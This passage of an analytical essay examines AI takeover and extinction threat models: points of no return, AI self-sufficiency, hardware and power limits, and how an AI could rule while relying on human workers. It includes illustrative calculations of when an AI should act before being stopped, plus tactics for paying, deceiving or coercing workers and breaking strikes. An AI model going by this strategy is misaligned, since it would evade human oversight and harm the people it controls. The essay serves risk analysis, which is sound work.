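A reader of the Observatory's reply complained that it changed the question, since RAND had deliberately considered only ways of killing everyone. The complaint has considerable merit, because the study set out to test whether AI could cause extinction, and its results are useful on that question. They are strong evidence against the common idea that an AI with access to nuclear weapons could quickly cause human extinction. RAND has studied loss of control elsewhere. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux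 et al., 2025), which Vermeer co-wrote, describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials and had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

The claim that an AI would fail without all four requirements is too broad. It may hold for an AI that attacks humanity directly, but one that takes control first could acquire some of the requirements later. The study's reassuring findings about nuclear war are also not evidence against a takeover, because an AI could use the threat of nuclear war to gain power even if an actual war would leave millions of survivors. The Observatory admits that its scenario is speculative and that calculation would do little to prove or disprove it.

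### Kokotajlo's point of no return

Anyone who hopes to prevent AI control or human extinction needs to know when prevention will stop being possible. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that people should plan around this point of no return. He was thinking partly of career choices. A person who spends six years gaining qualifications to work on AI risk may finish before any AI has taken power and still be too late to help.

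Kokotajlo defines the point of no return as the day when the people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He gives three illustrations of how it could come before a takeover:

- **An arms race.** One developer has a superhuman AI agent and has kept it confined. Nobody knows how to align such an agent, however, and other developers will soon build and release their own. There is too little time to convince them of the danger, and the only means of opposing their agents would be another unaligned one. The conquest itself might still take years.
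- **Profitable dependence.** Many weak, narrow AI systems have spread through the economy, and their abilities are improving much faster than the methods for making them safe. They earn so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow them down or keep them out of positions of power.
- **Ruined public debate.** AI is not very capable yet, except at persuasion. But persuasion tools have made everything so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI developers to take the risk seriously.

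In all of these situations, people have run out of time, influence or agreement, which a test of an AI model's abilities would not reveal. None of the situations requires an AI that has escaped, attacked anyone or acquired a robot, and in the last two there may be no AI that could form a plan to take over.

Passing the point of no return does not make a takeover certain. Suppose the risk of a takeover is 30% and nobody can lower it any further. The point of no return has passed, but there is still a 70% chance that no takeover will happen, for example because the advanced systems turn out to have harmless goals.

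### Whether there is such a date

One reader objected, in an exchange with Kokotajlo, that a point of no return exists only in relation to some set of possible interventions, so it is not a fact about the world in the way that the day of a takeover would be. The reader compared it to catching a falling ball in a net, where the last moment to catch the ball depends on how strong the net is. A ball dropped from rest gains about 9.8 metres per second every second. If the net breaks when the ball hits it at more than 19.6 metres per second, the last moment to catch the ball is two seconds after its release. A net that can withstand twice that speed allows four seconds.

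The reader also doubted that people would lose their influence over AI at any identifiable moment, because they had been losing small amounts of it for a long time. The reader's examples were the founding of OpenAI and 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not set aside his other work to focus on alignment.

Kokotajlo accepted most of this. He replied that he had defined the date relative to a particular group of people and the influence they have *now*, so opportunities they had already missed do not count. His original post also allowed that influence might fade over several years. On this view, the point of no return is when the group has lost most of its current influence.

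A small calculation shows what is left of the disagreement. Imagine that a group could lower the risk of takeover by 20 percentage points if it acted today, and that this figure halves every year. If a "significant" reduction means at least 5 points, the group has two years. If it means at least 1 point, the group has a little over four. The decline is the same in both cases, and the date depends on where one draws the line. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

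The date also depends on the measure. A treaty that takes five years to negotiate has an earlier deadline than an order to switch off a data centre, so asking when it will be too late for a particular measure is more useful than asking when it will be too late in general. Influence also does not have to decline steadily. Another participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's post observed that people are now trying to shape outcomes they cannot see and will know more later. A group could lose political influence for several years and still become better at reducing the risk if it learned enough about which measures work.

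However, gradual change sometimes has a last moment for action. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) model how people lose their say in collective decisions. Their model uses decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a question if their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would end that power. They propose to track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and how many of their members are human.

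Suppose a committee of five people decides everything by majority vote. Any three members can settle a question, so there are ten possible groups of three people who can do so. If an AI system replaces one person, four all-human groups of three remain. A second replacement leaves one such group, and a third leaves none. After the second replacement, the three remaining people can still vote the AI systems off the committee, but only if they all agree. After the third, the remaining two need an AI's vote to do it. Each replacement changes only one seat, but the third removes the people's formal power to reverse the process. They may lose that power in practice earlier, since three people do not always agree.

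It is harder to tell who is in control of a real institution than of this committee. In a RAND interview, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes "agenda control", in which an AI casts no vote but determines which options people see. The committee might keep all five of its human members and all ten of its human coalitions while choosing only among proposals that an AI had selected. Boudreaux thinks there might never be a clear, dramatic moment at which people lose their power to decide. He says they might be unable to get it back because the AI systems would have to agree to return it, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated.

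This could become a takeover without violence, which would need a great deal of delegated authority but hardly anything on RAND's list. Even for a more hostile takeover, Axios's list of abilities that still need much improvement includes long-term planning, concealment, evasion of oversight, access to real-world systems and resistance to shutdown, but not the power to kill everyone.

| Outcome | What it needs beforehand | What can come later, or never |
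|---|---|---|
| Lasting control | Enough power, access or authority to prevail over the people who could resist, and the means to defeat any attempt to reverse the result | The ability to kill everyone, or any wish to do so |
| Extinction | By direct attack: the four things on RAND's list, with some doubt about the last. After a takeover: whatever the takeover needed, and the rest before the last people die | Political control, if the attack is direct |
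| Point of no return | Circumstances in which no measure still available to people would lower the risk significantly | An AI that has escaped, attacked or made a plan, and the takeover itself |

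## Must an AI be able to survive without people before it takes over?

RAND's researchers listed the ability to run without human maintainers among the four things an AI would need to cause extinction. An AI that only wants control may have an easier task, because the people it rules could keep repairing its machines. What survival without people involves determines what the AI would need and when.

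### What self-sufficiency involves

In January 2026, Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed self-sufficient AI as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence", which she finds too vague to be useful. She means a population of AI systems that, together with its chips and the industry and robots that make and power them, could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She thinks such AI will more likely than not exist within ten years.

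An AI population surviving without people would have to maintain itself and grow. It would have to repair and eventually replace power lines, buildings and chips, which with present hardware would take swarms of robots. It could grow for a while by making its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. After that, it would need robots to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. Cotra expects that in the long run it would also have to find new raw materials, cope with pollution from its own industry and invent technology far beyond anything people have.

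The milestone depends on what people have automated as well as on what AI systems can do. Cotra imagines AI systems that could run the whole industry while people still build and maintain the power plants. If everyone died, those systems might struggle to build and deploy robots fast enough to save the grid. She also expects a period when nobody can tell whether AI is self-sufficient, because a few people still do odd jobs throughout the industry and it is unclear how replaceable they are.

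*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) likewise treats dependence on people as a matter of degree, which can decline in stages. Its example is a machine-run industry in space, which would take decades or even a century to build and would benefit from Earth's factories and equipment for most of that time. The industry might eventually put itself largely beyond human intervention without ever ruling the Earth, so AI could become self-sufficient without a takeover. People could also stay in command of an automated industry that could survive without them.

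Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, divided physical self-sufficiency into 21 technologies in five groups: maintaining and copying hardware, managing energy and materials, sensing, learning, and communication. He drew up the list by questioning ChatGPT and adding his own knowledge. He then had 2023-era chatbots rate the difficulty of each technology from 1 (solvable within a few months to several years) to 5 (possibly more than a century) under four assumptions: full human help, remote help, no help on Earth, and no help in space.

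In four of the five runs, the difficulty ratings rose as human help fell. Even with full help, the technologies might take several decades, and without help many of them might take a century or more. The fifth run used Google's Gemini in much the same way as the fourth but reversed the order. The chatbot rated the technologies as easiest for AI systems alone in space, which might master most of them within a few decades. Yamakawa warns against trusting these predictions too much, and the reversal supports that warning.

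Yamakawa's list of 21 technologies is more useful than the ratings, though an AI would not need everything on it. For example, the list includes the ability to judge by human ethical standards, which would hardly matter to an AI once there were no humans. Yamakawa also usefully distinguishes software from hardware. Faster computers speed up research on learning methods, but they do not speed up experiments on physical processes in the same way. An AI might therefore learn everything it could about chip factories from books and simulations and still need years of practice with the machines.

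### Why killing everyone might be suicide

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as if "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead". The research group AI Impacts responded to this picture in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (2023), where "TAI" stands for transformative AI. Both sides can lose a conflict, and AI Impacts argued that an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably destroy itself too. The argument runs as follows:

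1. AI systems need electricity from a grid that people operate. People also replace its many parts and make the replacements.
2. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs, last about five to seven years.
3. Making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Each stage depends on a few companies, and the stages are in different parts of the world.
4. Much of the necessary knowledge is unwritten. Engineers learn it through experience and apprenticeship, and other organisations have found it difficult to copy.
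5. An AI could be confident that it had mastered all this work only by trying it.
6. So an AI that killed everyone without trying it first would be gambling with its own survival, and with any long-term goals it had.

This is a strategic reason for an order, and it applies only to an AI with long-term goals.

AI Impacts considers several objections. An AI might work out how to do everything by itself, but it would be relying on skills it had never tested. Robots with hands as good as human ones would reduce the risk without removing it, since most people have excellent hands and still could not make a chip. The AI could force or persuade the experts to keep working until it had learned their skills. But it would need the cooperation of all the relevant people around the world, which seems much harder than winning over a small group of its own choosing.

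The AI could also practise beforehand. AI Impacts replies that people would notice an AI making semiconductors or maintaining its own grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its aims. This objection depends on the practice looking suspicious. Cotra expects AI companies and chipmakers to race to automate their own production as soon as AI can do the work, because that would be faster and cheaper. An AI could then practise openly by doing work that factory owners had asked it to do. AI Impacts also warns that people might ask an AI to show that it could rebuild itself, which it calls an obviously dangerous request.

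The last objection is that an AI might not care whether it survived. AI Impacts answers that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to gather resources and kill everyone, but concedes that some people kill others and then themselves. One reader worried about an AI that seizes much of the world's computing power without thinking through the consequences, and later needs a repair that nobody is left to make. An AI like this might well appear before one that could plan for its own survival. The result would be a catastrophe, though not a takeover, because the AI would not hold power for long.

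#### Can an AI learn what nobody has written down?

The fourth premise came up again in the debate between Cotra and Lee. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and the textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know things such as which settings prevent a particular fault in a particular machine.

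Cotra answered that companies might already have trained AI systems on this knowledge, because automating those jobs would be profitable. Or the AI systems might be so good at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee replied that the routine work in chip factories is probably automated already, and that people are there mainly for when something goes wrong. If so, companies may have little data on the cases that matter most.

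Lee's example understates one difficulty for the AI. The people who restarted his factories would still have electricity, suppliers and billions of other workers, while an AI that had killed everyone would have none of these. But the example also overstates how good the AI's chips would need to be. People want chips that are cheap and fast enough to sell, and an AI with no competitors could make do with much worse ones.

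Another reader of the AI Impacts post thought it exaggerated the difficulties because it never treated them as problems an AI would try to solve. This reader wrote that an AI would certainly need people for more than zero days, and that the interesting question is how many more. The reader suggested considering how someone with as much influence as people might realistically give an AI in the next decade or two, such as the chief financial officer of a medium-sized technology company, could help an AI keep running without people. A chief financial officer could probably approve on-site power generation or a larger stock of spare parts, both of which have ordinary business uses. These measures would not replace the chip industry, but they could let an AI run longer without people.

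### When an AI might act before it was ready

AI Impacts assumes that a prudent AI would secure its supply chain before killing everyone. But the AI would only need to be confident that it could secure one later. Existing chips would keep working for some time after the chip factories closed. Fuel stocks would last longer if only data centres needed power, though many power stations cannot run steadily far below their normal output. The AI could also use materials and machines that had belonged to people.

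Waiting is risky too. *But why would the AI kill us?* stresses the danger of a rival: people who have built one superintelligence could build another if left unchecked. An AI might therefore act before it was self-sufficient if two conditions held:

- Rebuilding takes less time than the shortest buffer, which is how long the existing hardware, power and stocks would last without human labour.
- The chance of failing to rebuild is smaller than the chance that someone stops the AI while it waits.

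The condition about time is too strict if "rebuilding" means rebuilding everything. An AI only has to restore each thing it depends on before the supply of that thing runs out. For example, if it can restore power on its own, it does not have to finish a chip factory before the grid fails.

The condition about risk is a specific case of the earlier choice between attempting a takeover now and preparing for longer. Here, the only alternative to acting now is waiting until the AI is fully self-sufficient.

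An AI could also wait for only part of the time it needs to become self-sufficient. Suppose that there is a 10% chance each year that someone stops it, and that its ability to rebuild improves quickly at first and then more slowly. (All the numbers here are illustrative.)

| Years waited | Chance that nobody has stopped it | Chance that it could then rebuild | Chance of succeeding overall |
|---|---|---|---|
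| 0 | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| 2 | 81% | 65% | 53% |
| 3 | 73% | 75% | 55% |
| 4 | 66% | 80% | 52% |
| 10 | 35% | 100% | 35% |

This AI would do best to act after three years, even though it would still have a one-in-four chance of failing to rebuild. If it waited the full ten years to be certain it could rebuild, someone would probably stop it first. So even a cautious AI with long-term goals might act well before it was self-sufficient. But if the chance of being stopped were only 1% a year, the AI would do best to wait the full ten years and would succeed about 90% of the time.

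The comparison leaves out a third option, controlling people without killing them, which may be better for the AI than either. An AI that could do this would no longer risk being stopped by people, and its buffers would not start to run down because people would still be doing the maintenance. Killing everyone early makes sense only if the AI would find that easier than controlling them.

### How long the hardware would last

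Suppose that GPUs last six years on average, in the middle of AI Impacts's range, and that they fail at a constant rate. The share still working after *t* years is then

*e*^(−*t*/6).

Half would have failed after about four years. The share would fall to 5% after 6 × ln 20, or about 18 years.

A constant failure rate is probably too optimistic an assumption, because it means that an old chip is no more likely to fail than a new one. If lifetimes instead followed a bell curve with a mean of six years and a standard deviation of one year, only 5% of new chips would still be working after 7.6 years. But an AI could keep most of its chips switched off as spares. If it needed only a twentieth of them at a time, and the spares did not age in storage, twenty batches would last six years each, or 120 years in total. Real spares would age somewhat, so 120 years is an upper limit for this example.

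The usefulness of the remaining chips depends on how many an AI needs for each task. If 100 million chips fell to 5 million after 18 years, and each could run an AI with the abilities of a skilled person, the AI would have the equivalent of 5 million experts. But if operating one robot took 10,000 chips, the AI could operate only 500 robots. If restarting chip production took 30 years, less than 1% of the original chips would still be working by then, assuming a constant failure rate.

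Electricity would run out much sooner than working chips, because a grid without operators might fail within days or weeks. Chips are useless without power, so power is the binding limit. Suppose, again for illustration, that the grid lasts two weeks and an independent supply takes a year to set up. The AI must then start setting it up at least 50 weeks before everyone dies. If a basic chip industry takes 15 years to build and enough chips last for 18, the AI can start building that industry after everyone dies.

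Fifteen years may be too short. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says TeraFab chip fab may be the only answer*, the new Japanese chipmaker Rapidus expects to spend about $32 billion to develop an advanced manufacturing process and build one factory. Rapidus can also buy equipment and materials from the rest of the world economy, while an AI alone would have to make or find them. But Rapidus is spending that much to compete with the best chipmakers, which an AI on an empty planet would not have to do.

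### One chip, one solar panel and two robots

If electricity is the binding limit, an AI with its own small power supply might need very little else to begin. People debated such a case in response to *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), an essay by Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn as the brain does. Byrnes expects a new kind of AI to go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years at most, and to need very little computing power. It would therefore appear in a world much like today's, without an automated economy to support it.

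A sceptic in the discussion accepted these premises for the sake of argument but doubted that such an AI could take over quickly. The sceptic argued that robots and solar-powered chips depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it.

A defender of Byrnes's view replied with a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth dies at the same moment. One AI is left, as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a chip connected to a solar panel and controls two robots remotely. Each time the robots salvage another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. The robots can also repair one another and build more robots from salvaged parts.

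The defender asked what would break within weeks or months. Solar cells can work for 30 years. GPUs may last for decades, especially since an AI that could not replace them would keep them cool and free of dust. Students have built fingerless robots for $20,000 that can vacuum and cook a meal. The AI would need a long time before it could run a chip industry, but the defender thought it would have that time.

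The sceptic answered that the power stations would fail, leaving the AI without electricity within two weeks. The defender replied that the AI had a solar panel and would not need the grid. Many home solar systems shut down when the grid does, but a resourceful electrical engineer could solve that problem with common parts, and presumably so could this AI. The sceptic had missed the assumption that the AI had its own power supply and, given that assumption, agreed that an AI could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though painfully and slowly.

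#### What the concession leaves open

An AI that rebuilds industry slowly may run out of working chips first. The sceptic guessed earlier in the discussion that without modern industry, AIs would need at least 300 to 3,000 years to restart robot production. With 100 million chips and a constant failure rate, the last chip would probably fail after a little more than a century. If the sceptic's guess is right, the AI would run out of chips unless it learned to make crude ones much sooner.

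The defender thought that it could. The existing chip industry developed to make chips cheaply in huge numbers, and a much simpler one might be possible. For example, machines that draw circuits with a beam of electrons are far easier to build than the best optical ones, but so slow that an AI might need millions of them. No company would pay for that, but an AI with no customers might still build them. This answers the claim that an AI would have to copy today's supply chain, but leaves open how long the simpler one would take to build.

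Spare parts are another difficulty. The robots can multiply only if each makes, on average, more than one working replacement before it breaks for good. Suppose that they build two robots for every one they lose, and that the builds and losses happen independently. The chance that the whole population eventually dies out is then (1/2)^*n*, where *n* is the starting number of robots. That is 25% for two robots but only about 0.1% for ten. If they lose robots faster than they build them, the population will eventually die out whatever its starting size. Robots built from salvaged parts may also be less reliable than the ones that built them, so a population that grows at first might not keep growing.

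The story's starting conditions are in some ways too favourable to the AI, because all the people die at once and leave warehouses, tools and solar panels undamaged. An AI that had fought a war might inherit much less, and one that needed a whole data centre to think as well as von Neumann could not begin with a single chip. But two robots may be fewer than an AI would really have. In her debate with Lee, Cotra said that companies were already producing thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, though she agreed that they were not very useful yet. An AI with access to a few hundred good ones would have a much safer start.

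### Which parts must come first

Cotra is right that an AI that kills everyone before it can survive alone will stop running too. But her definition includes the ability to grow indefinitely, which an AI would not need when the last person died. To survive a sudden human extinction, it would already need electricity that did not depend on human work, enough chips to run on, and enough robots to repair one another and build more. It would also already have to be good at learning physical work by trial and error. No known AI meets all of these requirements.

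The AI could develop most of the other capabilities later. It might have a decade or two to begin making chips, or only a few years if its existing ones wear out quickly and it has few spares. It could put off mining while it could still salvage metal from cities. Technology far beyond what humans have developed could wait until growth made it necessary, and an AI content with a modest population might never need it.

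*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* points out that if people survive the takeover, an AI might gain sole control without any robots by forcing them to serve it. In the post's main scenario, an AI first takes over one country in secret, then spends about a year building robots there, and only then attacks the rest of the world. The AI can therefore build the robots after it takes over the first country, but it needs them before it can conquer the others.

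Even if people survive, an AI may need a secure electricity supply before it can hold control. An AI cannot run without power but people can live without it, so opponents might cut the power even if doing so greatly harmed them. The AI would therefore need a supply they could not reach or some way to stop them from cutting it off. It would not yet need to make its own chips.

Once its control was secure, the AI could also avoid most of the difficulties that AI Impacts describes. It would no longer have to hide its practice or depend on untested skills to survive. It could learn to run the power stations and chip factories while the engineers were still there to correct its mistakes.

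## Could an AI hold power while it still relies on human labour?

An AI can hold power over people it depends on only if they can't or won't use that dependence against it. For example, engineers who keep the power stations running for an AI could also stop running them. If a strike could bring the AI down, the AI would not have taken over.

Human rulers have always held power while relying on other people's labour. Their subjects could in principle have brought them down by refusing to work, and sometimes they did. In March 1920, rebel troops seized Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, as chancellor of Germany. The elected government fled, but workers across the country went on strike, many officials ignored Kapp's orders, and he gave up after four days.

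Other strikes have failed. In September 1944 about 30,000 Dutch railway workers stopped work to hinder the German occupiers. The Germans brought in their own railwaymen to run the trains their army needed, and for several weeks they banned food shipments to the west of the country. The ban contributed to a famine that killed some 20,000 people that winter. Unlike Kapp, who had nobody to replace the people who refused to work for him, the Germans could replace enough of the railwaymen, and the strikers' own families needed the trains too.

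### What an AI would need to keep people working

The simplest way for an AI to get human labour is to pay for it. The AI would need money, a company or some other way to employ people, and an economy in which wages still buy something. Its employees would not have to like it or even know that they worked for it. But people who take a job for the salary may leave when they learn what the work is for, so payment works best while the purpose stays hidden or seems harmless.

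An AI could also persuade people that its rule is good for them, or that it isn't ruling at all. It wouldn't have to convince everyone, because a few hundred officials and managers who trusted it could direct a very large number of people who had no opinion about it.

Coercion requires finding out who is disobeying and punishing them. Until machines can do the punishing, it also requires police and soldiers, who are workers themselves and could also refuse. An AI without armed robots therefore can't rule by force alone. It has to pay or persuade its enforcers, though a small loyal force can control a much larger population.

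An AI with delegated authority could rely on existing habits of obedience. If it already schedules shifts and approves spending at a power company, the staff will keep following its instructions because they are used to doing so. But whoever gave the AI its authority can take it back, so the AI would have to make sure that those people never wanted to, or that they could no longer manage without it.

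### What people would need to use their leverage

Workers would first have to learn, while the AI still needed them, that it held power and that they had reason to oppose it.

Workers would also have to act together. If one engineer resigns, the AI hires another, and each worker is better off if the others take the risk. Strikes usually depend on unions, meetings and trusted leaders. People organising against an AI would need to communicate in a way it could not read or disrupt, which would be difficult if it ran the networks.

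Finally, workers would need the physical means to stop the work, and they would have to outlast the AI. Suppose an AI has enough fuel to run its data centres for six weeks, while the cities have enough food for two. A complete strike would shut down the AI in the seventh week, but people depend on the same industries and would start to go hungry in the third. So although the AI would depend on human labour, it could try to break the strike by offering to restore deliveries to any town that went back to work.

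### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

How much leverage workers have depends on what the AI would lose without them. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, proposes measuring automation by how far a sector's output would fall if people stopped working in it. Until now the answer has been 100% in every major sector. Farmers produce far more with tractors and harvesters than medieval peasants did without them, but if nobody farmed, the machines would stand idle. Cotra defines three thresholds:

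- **Adequacy:** machines can produce something without people, however slowly, so the loss is less than 100% for the first time.
- **Parity:** removing the AI systems would slow the sector more than removing all the people.
- **Supremacy:** output would rise if people left, because working with them costs more than they contribute.

Suppose that people and machines together produce 100 units in a sector. If people alone would produce 20 and machines alone 5, the machines have reached adequacy but not parity. They reach parity when they can produce more than 20 alone, and supremacy when they can produce more than 100. Chess programs reached supremacy long ago. A person paired with a chess program can do as well as the program alone by accepting all its moves, but the person adds expense without improving the play.

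Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. In April 2026 she thought AI systems had probably not reached adequacy in research. She expected that without people they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she would not have been shocked if they had already passed that threshold, and she expected them to do so within a couple of years. She thought parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy a further year at most. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines* puts her forecast for research parity in early 2030, which would place research supremacy around the start of 2031.

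In a post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes the three production milestones as following from the research milestones. AI systems that had improved themselves this far could learn new skills from much less data, including how to operate robots, mines and chip factories. The remaining work would mainly be to build enough machines and install AI in enough places. Adequacy in production is roughly what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, which she thinks will more likely than not exist by 2036. Parity and supremacy in production would come later.

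Cotra writes that by the time of production supremacy, every country would rely on a fully automated military and AI systems could take over trivially. But takeover may be possible long before it is trivial, so this does not show that takeover requires production supremacy. The order of the milestones is only a forecast. Cotra expects research to come first because it is closer to automation and because better AI would help automate factories. If companies built excellent robots before they automated AI research, production could reach adequacy first.

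#### The dates since November 2026

The forecast for research has already moved. In November 2026, METR reported that the AI company Anthropic had improved its models' capabilities about twice as fast over the previous year as in the year before, and that AI automation was probably most of the reason the faster pace was continuing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what this implies about the researchers:

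1. Capabilities depend on computing power as well as on better methods. To double overall progress, researchers must improve their methods two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that speed-up, or about four to nine times.
3. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Her rough estimate is ten times.

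Anthropic's staff had informally estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times, but a tenfold speed-up does not amount to parity. On Cotra's assumptions, removing the AI systems would leave a tenth of the research labour and slow progress on methods to about a third of its present rate (the square root of a tenth). The AI systems would reach parity only if they could sustain more than a third of the present rate by themselves. They might not, because people and AI could both be nearly indispensable, like farmers and tractors.

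In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all its human ones than employ the world's best researchers without AI. This milestone is very close to Cotra's research parity, and their forecast is almost three years earlier than her April date.

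METR's finding concerns research, not mines or power stations. If AI systems reach research parity in 2027 and can't run their own industry until the mid-2030s, they will do most of the intellectual work for several years while people do most of the physical work. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks a takeover could happen within 6 to 12 months. If it did, the AI would almost certainly have to govern with a human workforce.

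Until AI production reaches adequacy, a complete and lasting strike would eventually stop every AI. Between adequacy and supremacy, the AI systems could keep going but would lose nearly all their output, which might still be fatal if they had a rival with willing workers. After supremacy, a strike would do them no harm. But both sides may be unsure which threshold has been passed, because nobody would hand the work over to machines that could barely do it, and so nobody would see them succeed. Cotra makes this point about research.

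### Thousands of workers or tens of millions?

In their June 2026 debate, Cotra kept to her ten-year forecast for self-sufficient AI, while Lee put the chance of it within 20 years at less than 10%. His median was 50 years, and he thought there was a 10% to 20% chance that it would never happen.

Lee, a journalist who has written about robots for years, expected a gap of 10 to 20 years between the first humanoid robot that can do what a person does and a supply of 100 million to a billion cheap, easily repaired ones. He argued mainly from experience. Six years earlier, he had watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus. They worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. He also cited Waymo's self-driving cars, which had handled 99% of situations correctly ten years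 before, though nobody could predict how long the remaining 1% would take.

Cotra thinks that today's robots are limited more by their control software than by their bodies. If she is right, better AI could make existing designs much more useful, and forecasters could extrapolate from the growth in robot production, as they do for solar panels. Lee replied that production figures leave out repairs. A robot won't replace a worker if it has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor, however many robots the factory makes.

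Cotra and Lee then discussed a weaker milestone, which matters more for an AI that rules people. Cotra asked when a thousand people without special skills could keep an AI population running if they wore cameras and earpieces and the AI told them what to do. Lee thought it would take tens of millions of people, but he agreed that AI could direct a society in this way a decade or more before robots could replace everyone. He said he hoped people wouldn't put up with it.

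Cotra was imagining millions of robots, with people doing only the odd jobs. Lee still thought thousands of people would be too few, for two reasons. First, the odd jobs are scattered around the world. If the AI needs a resource from a mine in Chile, and robots do 99% of the work there, someone still has to be in Chile to do the other 1%. Second, if an AI needed only a thousand people, it could use bad robots instead and replace them whenever they broke.

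The argument about bad robots is a good one. It suggests that an AI would not need people in the low thousands for long, because by the time it needed so few, it could almost manage without any. The example of the mine in Chile is less convincing, because Lee had in mind all the products of a modern civilisation, and an AI population would have no use for most of them. Neither Lee nor Cotra had counted the jobs, though. Cotra guessed that the present AI population needs tens of millions of people, and said she would like someone to map the whole industry and track the number over time.

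She had a specific reason for wanting it. Once an AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, it might get by with a small group that it had coerced or that was willing to join it. Suppose that one adult in 10,000 would knowingly work for an AI that ruled everyone else. There are roughly 6 billion adults, so the AI would have 600,000 volunteers. That would be 60 for every job if it needed 10,000 workers, but only enough to fill 6% of the jobs if it needed 10 million. It would have to pay, deceive or threaten the rest. (The share of volunteers is illustrative, and many of them would have the wrong skills or live in the wrong place.)

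If Lee's numbers are right, an AI would need the cooperation of ordinary people in many countries for decades. This would make open tyranny harder, but it would do little to prevent an AI from ruling people who are content with their jobs.

### How quickly machines could replace the workers

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note its authors call rough, divides the growth of an AI-run economy into stages. AI would first direct human workers, then run factories where robots make more robots, and perhaps eventually use nanotechnology (machines that build things on a very small scale).

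In the first stage, workers would wear phones or other sensors, and AI would watch what they did, advise them from moment to moment and coordinate whole projects. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Individual workers might produce twice as much and better-run firms three times as much, and the number of manual workers might double as people left office jobs that AI had taken over. This stage requires no new robots, so it could begin soon after AI became good enough at planning.

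While an AI still relied on human labour, people's physical work would be worth more than ever, which should improve their bargaining position. But a system that monitored every worker through a camera and microphone to give useful advice would also be very good at detecting a strike before it began.

Forethought expects the robot factories to come later because physical tasks are more varied, data about them is expensive to collect, and building a factory takes longer than starting another copy of a program. These are economic reasons to expect that order, and they don't show that an AI must direct people before it can use robots.

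#### Doubling every year

Forethought estimates the initial growth of robot factories in two ways. The first uses US manufacturers, which own physical capital worth about twice the value they add each year and so would need about two years to reproduce it. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. The second assumes a robot costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, because it works day and night and is more productive than the average person. It would pay for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to one or two years because building new factories also takes time, then shortens it to about a year because AI would make the robots cheaper to design and produce.

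A more detailed calculation in Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) gives a similar figure. Binder used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. He applied John von Neumann's method for computing the fastest rate at which an economy could expand if it made all its own inputs. Treating workers as one more product, in the form of robots and chips, he found that the economy could double its physical output about once a year. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changed the result, because they are a small part of the total. Including the time it takes to build factories lengthened the doubling time, but it stayed well below two years.

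Binder calculates that an automated economy would double every 20 months even if it reinvested only half of its output. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes, and because extra factories are useless without extra workers.

Yearly doubling describes an economy that is already automated. Binder expects total output to take several years to double from its present level, because there are few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, and two more to double again. If an automated sector began at 1% of the economy (an illustrative figure) and doubled every year while everything else stayed the same size, it would take between six and seven years to become the larger part. An AI that took power at the beginning of that period would depend on the human economy for most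 of it.

#### Objections to rapid growth

There are reasons to expect a slower start. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that new factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries. A shortage of high-precision gears currently limits world production to about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, though that is about 30 times present output. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes a sceptical view in which regulations, slow construction and limited computing power spread the whole transition over decades.

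Binder accepts that regulation and slow adoption would delay the growth but doubts they would prevent it. If one country refused the robots, another would accept them and grow rich. He argues that running out of minerals would not stop the growth either, because mining is only about 1% of output and could become far more expensive without slowing the rest of the economy much. Cheap oil would run out, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels altogether would take closer to two years than one to double.

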